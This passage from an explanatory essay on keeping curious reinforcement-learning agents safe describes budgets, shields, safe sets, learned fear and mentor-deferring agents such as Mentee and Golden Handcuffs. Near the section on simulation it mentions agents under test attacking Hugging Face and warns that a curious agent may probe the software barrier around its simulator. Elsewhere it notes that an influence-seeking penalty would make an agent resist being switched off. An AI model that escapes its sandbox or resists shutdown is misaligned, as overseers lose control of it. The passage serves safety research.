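where E is the average over everything that could happen. The reward may include a curiosity bonus. If the designer simply subtracted 10 points of reward for each injury, a bonus of 11 would make an injury worthwhile. With a separate budget, no bonus is large enough to justify going over it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe this separation as a protection against agents that earn high reward through harmful behaviour.

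However, the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose bumping into a trolley costs 1 point, killing a patient costs 100,000, and the budget is 1 point per night, without discounting. A robot that bumps into one trolley every night stays within this budget, and so does one that never touches a trolley but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a patient each night. A fleet of 1,000 robots of the second kind would kill three or four patients a year.

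A budget d for average total cost also limits the chance of a disaster. Since costs are never negative, the chance that the total reaches some level C is at most d/C (Markov's inequality). A designer who wants the one-in-a-million bound from the hospital certificate can therefore give injuries a separate budget, count each injury as a cost of 1, and set d to 0.000001.

Discounting can make the budget ineffective against later injuries. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 1,400 has a weight of 0.99^1,400, or about 0.0000008, so a robot that was certain to injure someone at that step, and at no other, would satisfy the budget. At one step per second, the injury would come after about 23 minutes.

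The designer also has to know which harms to count. If the limit covers only injuries, a robot can flood bathrooms on the ward without the damage counting towards it. With many learning methods for constrained problems, the agent learns how much harm an action causes by trying it, so it may exceed the limit during training even if the final policy stays within it.

### Checking each action

A shield checks every action before the agent carries it out. To build a shield, the designer needs a safety rule and an abstract model, which leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule but lists every possible outcome of each action.

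For example, a rule might forbid a robot from ever entering a stairwell. The model divides the corridor into squares 1 to 5, with the stairwell after square 5, and the robot can move forward, move back or stay. Squares 1 to 3 are level, so each action there works as intended. Squares 4 and 5 slope downwards, and the robot may slide one square forward there whichever action it takes.

The designer works backwards from the stairwell. Square 5 is unsafe because every action there could end in the stairwell. Square 4 is then unsafe too, because every action there could end in square 5. Square 3 is safe because the robot can stay or move back. The calculation stops once a round finds no more unsafe squares. The shield permits only actions whose possible outcomes are all safe squares. If the robot proposes to move forward from square 3, the shield makes it stay or move back instead.

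A shield that looked only one step ahead would have let the robot drive onto square 4, where no action is safe. But looking one step ahead is enough if the robot can always stop where it is. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-step shield for a robot that maps unknown terrain. The robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay put. The shield rules out moves that leave the map, enter an obstacle or cut a corner between two obstacles, and replaces a forbidden move with the permitted one closest in direction.

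The robot's reward is largely intrinsic, because it earns a point for every square it discovers. The researchers trained policies with eight versions of the reward, four of which deducted a point each time the shield intervened. They ran each policy in 100 randomly generated simulations. With the fullest version, which also took account of how much unknown terrain lay nearby, the median run mapped 95% of the area in about 605 steps. With the sparsest version, which rewarded only a nearly complete map and had no deduction, the median run mapped 6.7% in 1,000 steps.

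Policies trained with the deduction generally needed fewer interventions per action. Interventions became more common as the researchers added obstacles and less common on larger maps. The study reports these shares only in plots, which don't support a numerical comparison. The researchers also tested the framework on a four-legged robot in small arenas with toy-brick obstacles. In ten arenas of 4 by 5 metres, the robot had mapped more than 95% of the area after 13 steps.

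A low intervention count is weak evidence that the drive has become harmless. The policy may have learned to avoid the places where the shield intervenes, but still head for them once somebody removes the shield. A certificate should therefore cover the policy and the shield together. A rising count could be a useful warning, since a curious robot that has explored all the permitted squares may start to propose forbidden ones more often.

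The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. In the laboratory, cameras tracked the robot's exact position, and the obstacles didn't move. In a hospital, a patient could step into a square after the robot has scanned it, and the shield would then allow the robot to hit them. If, contrary to the model, the slope in the corridor began at square 3, the shield would let the robot drive onto it, and no safe action would then be available.

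### Keeping a way back

Another type of limit lets the agent explore only if it can probably return to its starting state. Moldovan and Abbeel's method permits only policies that give the agent at least a chosen probability of getting back whenever it has to stop exploring. The method works with most exploration bonuses, because the bonus only affects which of the permitted policies the agent prefers. Finding the best permitted policy is computationally intractable in general, so the method searches a smaller set of policies that it can guarantee to be safe and may miss better ones.

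The required probability of return has to be high if the agent makes many trips. If each trip independently has a 99% chance of return, the chance of returning from all 100 trips is about 37%.

The calculation also has to treat uncertainty correctly. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% chance to a door locking behind it for good. Its chance of return is 50% no matter how many times it tries to open the door from inside, because a locked door stays locked. Treating the attempts as independent would wrongly give a 99.9% chance of return after ten attempts.

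Return-preserving exploration addresses the irreversible states that make curiosity hard to test. It needs reasonable prior beliefs about how the environment works, because a robot whose prior beliefs leave out self-locking doors will overestimate its chance of getting out. It also protects the agent's own future options better than other people's. A robot that knocks over an infusion pump can usually still drive back to its charging point. The designer could require the robot to restore the pump as well, but strictly requiring it to undo all its effects would forbid almost every action, because even waking a patient can't be undone.

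### Growing a safe set

An agent can also start from a small set of safe states and add to it as it gathers evidence. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this type for robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover skidding on sand. Each state has an unknown danger score and is unsafe if that score exceeds a known threshold. The robot measures the score in each state it visits, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements to calculate lower and upper bounds on every state's score.

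The method assumes that the score changes smoothly. If z is a state in the safe set, u(z) its upper bound and L the fastest possible change in the score, the robot provisionally accepts a new state x when

u(z) + L · distance(x, z) + ε ≤ threshold

where ε is a margin for noise.

Suppose the threshold is 4, the score at the robot's position is at most 2, L is 0.8 per metre and ε is 0.2. The robot can accept ground up to 2.25 metres away as safe, because 2 + 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 = 4. If the lower bound on the score is 1, the same calculation with that bound gives 3.5 metres. The ground between 2.25 and 3.5 metres away may therefore be safe, but the current measurement doesn't confirm it. The robot drives to the 2.25-metre mark and measures again. If the score there is at most 2.6, it can accept another 1.5 metres. If the upper bound is 3.8, it cannot accept any more ground from that point.

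Two further checks deal with random movement. First, the robot must be able to get back from every accepted state to the previous safe set, passing only through accepted states, however its movements turn out. Second, when it sets off for a new state, every place where it might end up must pass the same test. A square next to a crater fails the second check if the robot could skid into the crater on the way there.

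The method takes its targets from a separate exploration algorithm, which Shinde and colleagues explicitly allow to be unsafe. A curiosity drive could supply these targets, and the safe set would determine which of them the robot could reach.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that ignores randomness. They ran 80 trials of each method on a grid, where the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise ended up on one of two neighbouring squares. They also ran 425 trials of each with continuous movement, and 55 with a simulated arm that had to push past identical-looking containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far.

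| Trials | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| Grid | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous | The same, with loosening | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Containers | Earlier method | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| Containers | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
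| Containers | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the two zeros don't rule out failures. With no failures in 80 trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. With none in 55, the bound is 5.3%. These bounds assume independent trials, but the researchers used only eight grid maps and eleven arrangements of containers.

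"Loosening" means that the robot narrows its confidence bounds whenever it finds nothing further to explore. The upper bound starts several standard deviations above the estimate and can shrink to 1.45 standard deviations above it. At that level, about 7% of the bounds would be too low even if the statistical model were exactly right. With loosening, the robot reached its goal more often but also broke the safety limit more often. The rule is risky for a curious agent because it relaxes the limit when the agent has nothing new left to explore in the safe area. The container trials also used loosening.

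Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations in the continuous trials to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. One setting, the length scale, determines how far from a measurement the model still treats it as evidence. If it is too long, the robot takes unsafe actions, and if it is too short, the robot is needlessly cautious. The continuous version also no longer guarantees that the robot has a way back, so it can get stuck.

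All versions need a safe starting area, a sensor for danger, a model of how randomly the robot moves, and a good estimate of how smoothly danger varies. That estimate is doubtful in a hospital, because a corridor may be safe right up to the door of the drug cupboard, and measurements taken outside would not show what happens when the door opens.

### A safe policy to fall back on

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, combines a cost budget, a fallback and an intrinsic reward. The fallback is a prior policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly, perhaps one trained in a simulator or on old recordings. A second policy explores, and the prior policy takes over whenever the next exploratory action might exceed the budget.

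Before each real action, the method calculates

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q

where Q is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this one action and then follows the prior. The robot may take the action if the total is below the budget d. Otherwise the prior chooses instead. Q includes an extra charge for uncertainty, which is larger where the robot's learned model of the world is less reliable.

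Suppose the budget is 1, the robot has used 0.3 of it, and γᵗ is 0.9. The robot considers a shortcut through an unfamiliar storeroom. The model predicts a future cost of 0.4, and the charge for uncertainty is 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 1.11, which exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. Later, data from nearby places make the model more certain, and the charge falls to 0.2. The total is now 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.84, so the robot may take the shortcut.

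The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without hurting anyone. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over in the real world, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can do better by itself. When the researchers removed these early endings in two tasks, the robot kept incurring high costs.

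During this training, the policy also receives an intrinsic reward at every step:

(λ_explore + λ_expand) · ‖σ‖

Here ‖σ‖ is the model's uncertainty about what will happen next. The first weight encourages the policy to look for better ways of doing the task, and the second to gather data that will enlarge the set of policies the method can recognise as safe. The method therefore rewards uncertainty in simulation but uses it to restrict the robot in reality.

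Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget, including during learning. The proof has four main assumptions:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other.
- The environment, the rewards and the costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits.
- The environment's dynamics are simple enough, in a precise mathematical sense, for the agent to generalise from limited data.
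- The prior policy stays within the budget under every model of the environment that the initial evidence allows.

The model's uncertainty estimates must also be reliable, so that the true dynamics lie within the stated error bounds. None of these conditions restricts the exploring policy's objective. The researchers confirmed that the same check protects a version of the system with a different learning method, though that version learned more slowly.

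A second theorem concerns performance. It bounds the agent's total regret over N episodes, measured against the best policy within the budget, by a multiple of

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would increase the bound only tenfold, so the average loss per episode would shrink. Γ normally grows with N, and the result is useful only if it grows slowly.

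SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. It also performed at least as well as every competing method that did so. In another task, it worked from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

The researchers then trained a small remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres to a goal, repeating the experiment five times. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy and had stayed within its cost budget during training. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added very little. "Safe" here therefore means a low average of energy-weighted collisions and excursions from the arena, not the absence of any contact.

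These results fit the theory but do not test it for rare disasters. For the simulated tasks, the researchers usually estimated average cost from batches of 128 runs. A batch that size would contain no instance of an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run about 88% of the time. The practical version also estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, and the theorem covers it only if those estimates are reliable. If all the networks were wrong in the same way about an unfamiliar room, the penalty for uncertainty would be too small and the prior would take over too late.

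The assumption about noise seems less critical. SOOPER stayed within budget when a different type of noise disturbed its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policy matters more, since a robot that falls back on an unsafe policy has no protection left. A hospital robot with a one-in-a-million injury bound would also need two extensions that Wendl and colleagues leave to future work: limits on the probability of entering particular states, and learning in one continuous run without resets.

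### Smaller and neutral bonuses

Designers can also weaken the drive, most simply by reducing the bonus weight β over time. In the example with ten rooms and an unopened door, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 at any point in the first 40 steps would keep the door shut permanently. But the designer would have to know that the critical value is 0.52, which depends on the task rewards. A bonus that is small compared with the reward for cleaning may still determine what the agent does on a night when there is nothing to clean.

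A shrinking bonus also doesn't limit early exploration, when the drive is strongest and the agent knows least. Habits from that period can remain after the bonus has gone. A smaller bonus can be less safe, because an agent that explores too little may never learn where the dangers are. When Wendl and colleagues varied the weight of the intrinsic reward in SOOPER, performance was best at an intermediate value. The robot failed to enlarge its set of safe policies when the weight was too low and wasted time exploring when it was too high.

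Some bonuses leave the best policy for the task unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays the agent for changes in it:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state and s′ the next. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels out. If Φ has an upper and a lower limit, the first term vanishes as T grows. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus cannot make one policy better than another in the long run.

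For instance, let Φ be 1 in a storeroom and 0 in the hall, with γ = 0.9. Entering the storeroom gives a reward of 0.9. Leaving one step later gives −1, which is −0.9 when discounted to the time of entry, so the round trip adds nothing. The same cancellation made the indifferent robot and the storeroom-loving robot behave alike. A novelty bonus can take this form if the state includes the visit record. In a task that ends, the potential must be 0 at the end, so the agent then loses the reward it has gained from novelty.

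The guarantee covers only the best policy, as with the correction that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested, and the agent may not have learned that policy. The agent can still fall down the stairs during training, when the temporary bonuses influence what it tries. Even an agent that learns the best policy is only as safe as its task reward. In Leike and colleagues' box-pushing world, the best policy still pushes the box into a corner.

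### Learned fear of catastrophe

An agent can also learn a negative intrinsic reward for danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses such a reward to try to stop agents from repeating mistakes they had already learned to avoid. A common type of agent learns from a memory of recent experience. Once it avoids an accident for long enough, the accident drops out of the memory, and the agent may return to the behaviour that caused it. A tester could therefore observe a long period without accidents just before the next one.

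Their remedy adds a second neural network, the fear model F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it as dangerous, and it stores states further from any catastrophe as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both, so it always sees examples of danger, however rare they have become. The agent then learns from the reward

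r − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. If a stairwell's edge offers a novelty bonus of 0.2 and the fear model gives it a danger of 0.8, a λ of 0.5 turns the bonus into a net loss of 0.2.

The researchers built a simple game in which a player earns more reward the higher she climbs on a hill, but falls off if she goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stop in time, but later went back to walking over the edge. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The researchers also tested the fear model on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It increased the score in both Asteroids and Seaquest. Deaths fell in Asteroids, but the death rate in Seaquest stayed about the same.

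The fear model has to react early enough for the agent to avoid failure. In a task where agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short warning period kept failing because their fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. The researchers therefore extended the period to 20 moves.

According to a theorem, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. With ε = 1%, this limit is 0.005 for the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but 0.4 for the λ of 40 used in the hill game. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes.

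This method works only if the designer can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, and the agent survives it or has successors that can learn from it. The fear model can't learn from a harm that nobody labels, and it gives no protection the first time even a recognisable harm occurs. Learned fear is least reliable in situations the agent has never encountered, which is where curiosity is strongest. For example, an unopened drug cupboard has the highest possible count bonus, but the fear model has no examples of what opening it might do.

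### Keeping control over what happens next

Empowerment, the reward for having influence over the future, might help an agent detect danger before its first accident. A robot that falls down a stairwell or traps itself in a cupboard loses most of its influence. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes a safety filter that penalises moves into states with low empowerment. A hall with four working doors has an empowerment of 2 bits, and a cupboard that locks behind the robot has 0, so the filter would discourage the robot from entering the cupboard even if it had never been trapped before.

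Rifel plans to test several ways of estimating empowerment, first on a pendulum and then on a robot arm that has to move objects while avoiding forbidden zones. The penalty would start high and fall once the robot had learned basic safe behaviour. Rifel expects higher penalties to slow learning and reduce safety violations, but the proposal includes no measurements.

The only related result so far is discouraging, because Mantiuk and colleagues' agents hardly explored when rewarded for empowerment alone, although they did avoid lava. The filter also needs a good model of what the robot's actions do. A robot that has never encountered a self-locking door would treat the cupboard as an ordinary room with an exit.

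The measure covers only the robot's own influence, not other people's safety. Knocking over an infusion pump may leave that influence unchanged, and blocking a nurse's path may even increase it. A switched-off robot has no influence, so a penalty for losing influence would also penalise being switched off unless the designer makes an exception.

### Exploring only in simulation

The most complete separation is to use the intrinsic drive only in a simulator. The agent can then seek novelty recklessly without endangering people during training, and the designer deploys a frozen policy without the bonus. However, the policy may retain habits from training, and it may have learned to exploit features that exist only in the simulator, such as restarts after every accident.

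The designer needs a limit on how much the simulator can differ from reality. Suppose the simulator predicts that a robot needs 2 metres to stop, and the designer is confident that the error is at most 0.3 metres. A policy that starts braking 2.5 metres from a person stops in time under every model the designer considers possible. If a wet floor increases the true stopping distance to 2.8 metres, the robot hits the person, even though the policy always stopped in time in the simulator.

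SOOPER narrows such gaps by updating its model with real data, but collecting that data requires real exploration, which again needs a budget and a fallback. A simulator that the designer never updates avoids the risk of real exploration, but the agent can't learn from it about hazards that the designer left out.

The barrier between a software agent's simulator and the world is also software, and a curious agent may be motivated to explore it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

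## Agents that try everything and agents that defer to a mentor

Without the prior knowledge that shields, budgets and simulators need, an agent has to discover dangers as it explores. Cohen and colleagues proved that no exploration strategy can do this safely if it also guarantees that the agent will become optimal in every computable environment. Under that guarantee, for any event, such as the agent's own destruction or the injury of a patient, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses access to it.

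### What the guarantee promises

An environment is computable if a program could generate its observations and rewards, with the right probabilities, from the history so far. Computable environments include almost anything a person could describe exactly, such as a ward where a door locks permanently after its hundredth opening. The environment need not be ergodic, and it never restarts.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the average gap over time to shrink to zero. Suppose one lever pays out with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal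 agent's chance of pulling the worse lever must fall to zero. A weakly optimal agent may still pull it at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because these pulls become a vanishing fraction of all pulls.

Both standards depend only on how well the agent does from its current situation, so even a robot at the bottom of a stairwell can meet them. Theorists already knew that agents with stronger guarantees fall into traps, and the theorem shows that agents with even this weak guarantee do too.

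The proof also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For instance, a robot that gets 1 on every second step and 0 in between has a value of about 0.5. Without the assumption, an agent could be sure of near-maximal reward forever and have no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

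### Why the agent cannot stop trying

Suppose a hospital robot passes a drug cupboard again and again but opens it exactly three times in total. A second hospital could match the real one until the fourth opening and give the maximum reward forever after that. A program could generate this hospital too, so the guarantee covers it.

The robot never opens the cupboard a fourth time, so its experiences and behaviour are the same in both hospitals. In the imagined hospital, opening the cupboard has a value of 1 every time the robot passes. The value of what the robot actually does stays below some lower figure in the long run, say 0.9, by the No Heaven assumption. The robot therefore keeps falling short by at least 0.1 when it passes the cupboard, so it is not asymptotically optimal in the imagined hospital, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to 3,000 openings or any other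 finite number, so the robot must open the cupboard infinitely often.

The same reasoning extends to longer plans, such as opening the cupboard and then pulling out a shelf. The robot opens the cupboard infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one step away from completing the plan. If it completed the plan only finitely often, an imagined hospital that rewards the next completion would again expose a gap. Repeating the argument covers plans of any length, provided a program could carry out the plan and recognise the context in which it starts. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

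One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he worried that he might be missing a huge opportunity by never testing it. An asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would have to test it by jumping.

To get from the lemma to the theorem, suppose that some plan has at least a chance ε of destroying the robot whenever it carries the plan out. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most

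(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Attempts | Survival if ε is 1 in 1,000 | Survival if ε is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1 million | Practically 0 | 37% |
| 10 million | Practically 0 | 0.005% |

Each attempt carries a risk of at least ε, whatever has happened before. Since the agent never stops trying, its chance of surviving forever is zero, even if the attempts are not independent.

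The robot can escape destruction only if the opportunity disappears or the risk has no fixed lower limit above zero. If the chance of destruction were 10% on the first attempt and halved with each further attempt, the robot would have about an 81% chance of surviving forever. The theorem counts both cases as losing access to the event. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot in that position has lost a lot of ability. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It may not suit a hospital robot either, because a robot kept out of the stairwell by a reliable shield can no longer fall down the stairs but can still clean the wards.

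### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes what happens in unlimited time and gives no deadline by which any harm must occur. An agent that opened the cupboard only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the lemma, but at one step per second its tenth attempt would come after about 317 years. The theorem therefore can't be used to refute a certificate that covers 500 nights.

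The theorem applies only to agents with a particular guarantee, so it doesn't cover every agent with a curiosity drive. A count bonus or random network distillation doesn't provide that guarantee in general environments. Even an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t may fail to learn about features of its environment that appear less and less often. The theorem also doesn't cover a frozen policy.

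An agent can also decide that exploration is no longer worth the cost. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The uncertain action pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. The agent gives the last possibility a probability of 1/2, and gives each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, … a probability of

1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2))

so that a start at step 0 has a probability of 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

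At step 0, always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the uncertain action once has a 1/4 chance of revealing a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise, the agent gets nothing now and 0.5 from the next step on, which is worth 0.45. Trying once is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action again at step 100 and gets no reward. This means the action did not start giving reward by step 100, and the probability that it never will rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop exploring. If the action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

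This agent is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it may miss a better reward forever. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring in the same way. An agent that stops exploring is still not necessarily safe, since it may already have done harm or be wrong about what its preferred action does.

### Letting a mentor explore

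Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that sometimes chooses actions for it. Choosing actions demands less of the mentor than watching the agent and stepping in when something looks dangerous. For example, a cleaner who would never mix two particular fluids might not see the danger when a robot reaches for the second bottle.

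Mentee starts with prior beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and updates both by Bayes' rule. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. Its chance of deferring at any step is

Σₘ Σₖ min(1, ηG(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1))

where G(m, k) is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for m steps. The sums run over every length m and over k from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee asks. Including estimates from recent steps keeps the chance of deferring up long enough for the mentor to complete a run of m actions. With η = 0.1, each term reaches its maximum when Mentee expects to learn 10 bits per step. If every term did so, the chance of deferring would be exactly 1.

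With probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and in the long run the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, that its initial uncertainty is finite, and that it discounts the distant future. Because the uncertainty is finite, the amount Mentee expects to learn from the mentor can't stay large forever. Once it has little left to learn, it predicts accurately how well the mentor would do, so it would switch plans if its own were earning less.

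The mentor can be mediocre, and Mentee may outperform it. But the guarantee compares the two from the same history, so if Mentee has fallen down the stairs, it only has to do as well as a mentor starting from the bottom. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee's exploration is safe but the agent as a whole may not be. It could misjudge a ramp it has never used and drive off the edge while pursuing ordinary task reward.

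They tested an approximate version in a 10 by 10 grid world. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

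This test of caution was easy in one respect, because Mentee started with a complete list of what a square could be: empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It only had to learn where the traps were. A hospital robot may not start with a complete list of the kinds of hazard that exist.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

An agent can guard against dangers that nobody has listed by treating novelty as a warning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

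Suppose a robot gives a 90% probability to a model in which opening a cupboard is worth 0.8, 6% to one in which it is worth 0.7, and 4% to one in which it is worth 0. Driving past is worth 0.6 in all three. At 95% pessimism, the robot considers only the first two models, so opening the cupboard is worth at least 0.7, and the robot opens it. At 99%, it also considers the third model, where opening the cupboard is worth 0, so it drives past. The robot asks a mentor for help if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the robot's pessimistic estimate, or if every option has a worst case of 0.

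Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given complexity. For every such event, the agent's models include a twin of the real world in which all reward stops once the event happens. Until then, every observation fits the twin as well as it fits the real world, so experience can't eliminate it. The probability that the agent causes the event before the mentor does is at most

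(1 − p)/(c · w)

where p is the level of pessimism, w is the initial probability of the true world, and c is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the agent has to be 99.99999% pessimistic for a bound of 1%. A long initial period under the mentor's control can help, because it raises the probability of the true world before the agent starts to act.

The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Both actions have precedents, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from preferring the better one.

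### How Golden Handcuffs works

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L, which the real environment never gives. The agent maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from changing its behaviour and, as far as it knows, could lose a lot by doing so.

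If the agent gives a probability q to losing L at every step from now on, the value of its best plan is at most

1 − (L + 1)q

With L = 999, a probability of only 0.2% lowers this to −1, the point at which the agent must hand over to a mentor. After thousands of uneventful trips down a corridor, the agent has almost ruled out the loss on the next trip, but it has no such evidence about a cupboard that nobody has opened.

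At each step t, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a run of actions, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the expected value of the best plan. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random, who takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
3. If neither condition applies, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

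The random handovers let the agent learn strategies that it would never risk trying itself. They slowly become rarer. The table gives the figures for a discount factor of 0.99, calculated from the schedule and excluding the safety handovers.

| Step | Chance of a random handover | Length of the mentor's run | Share of actions by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
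| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

At one action per second, a human mentor would still be choosing about a quarter of the actions after 30 years. A smaller discount factor or a different schedule would shorten the runs, but the theorem on performance is for this schedule.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit on the safety handovers. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

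L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is again the initial probability of the true world. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 million steps.

The performance theorem bounds the agent's regret against its best mentor, measured as the number of steps at which some mentor with a non-negligible chance of selection would do better than the agent by at least ε. Over T steps, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), where ε is any small positive number. Ignoring ε, a thousandfold increase in T allows only a hundredfold increase in such steps. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's own history, so past disasters do not count against the agent.

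The constants in this result are enormous. One part of the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is

6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3)

Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed T. With L = 999, the bound is above T, and therefore uninformative, until T passes about 2 × 10²⁰. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

### The safety theorem

For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, from the history and the latest action, whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

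L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising part of the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on the event.

The proof uses the agent's prior, which includes every computable world and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. If a short program can detect E, the prior includes worlds that behave normally until that program detects E and then give a reward of −L forever. Each extra bit in the detection program can halve the probability of these worlds, so L has to double to compensate. When L is large enough, any action that would cause E for the first time has an expected value of −1 or less, and the optimising part may not take it.

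Golden Handcuffs covers all sufficiently simple events at once, including those the designer never thought of, so she doesn't have to name them in advance. If she could write a detector for every harm, she could build a shield from the detectors instead. The proof doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so the reward could include a curiosity bonus as long as the total stays between 0 and 1. The agent would then pursue the bonus only in ways that didn't involve simple unprecedented events.

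One accident by a mentor doesn't free the optimising part to repeat it. If it causes the nth occurrence of E, then

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

When the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences themselves. This also applies to useful novelties, so a mentor might have to demonstrate a better cleaning method dozens of times before the agent can adopt it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

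The theorem protects patients only if the mentors are safe. On the schedule in the table, mentors choose more than 700,000 of the first million actions. If each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury is over 50%.

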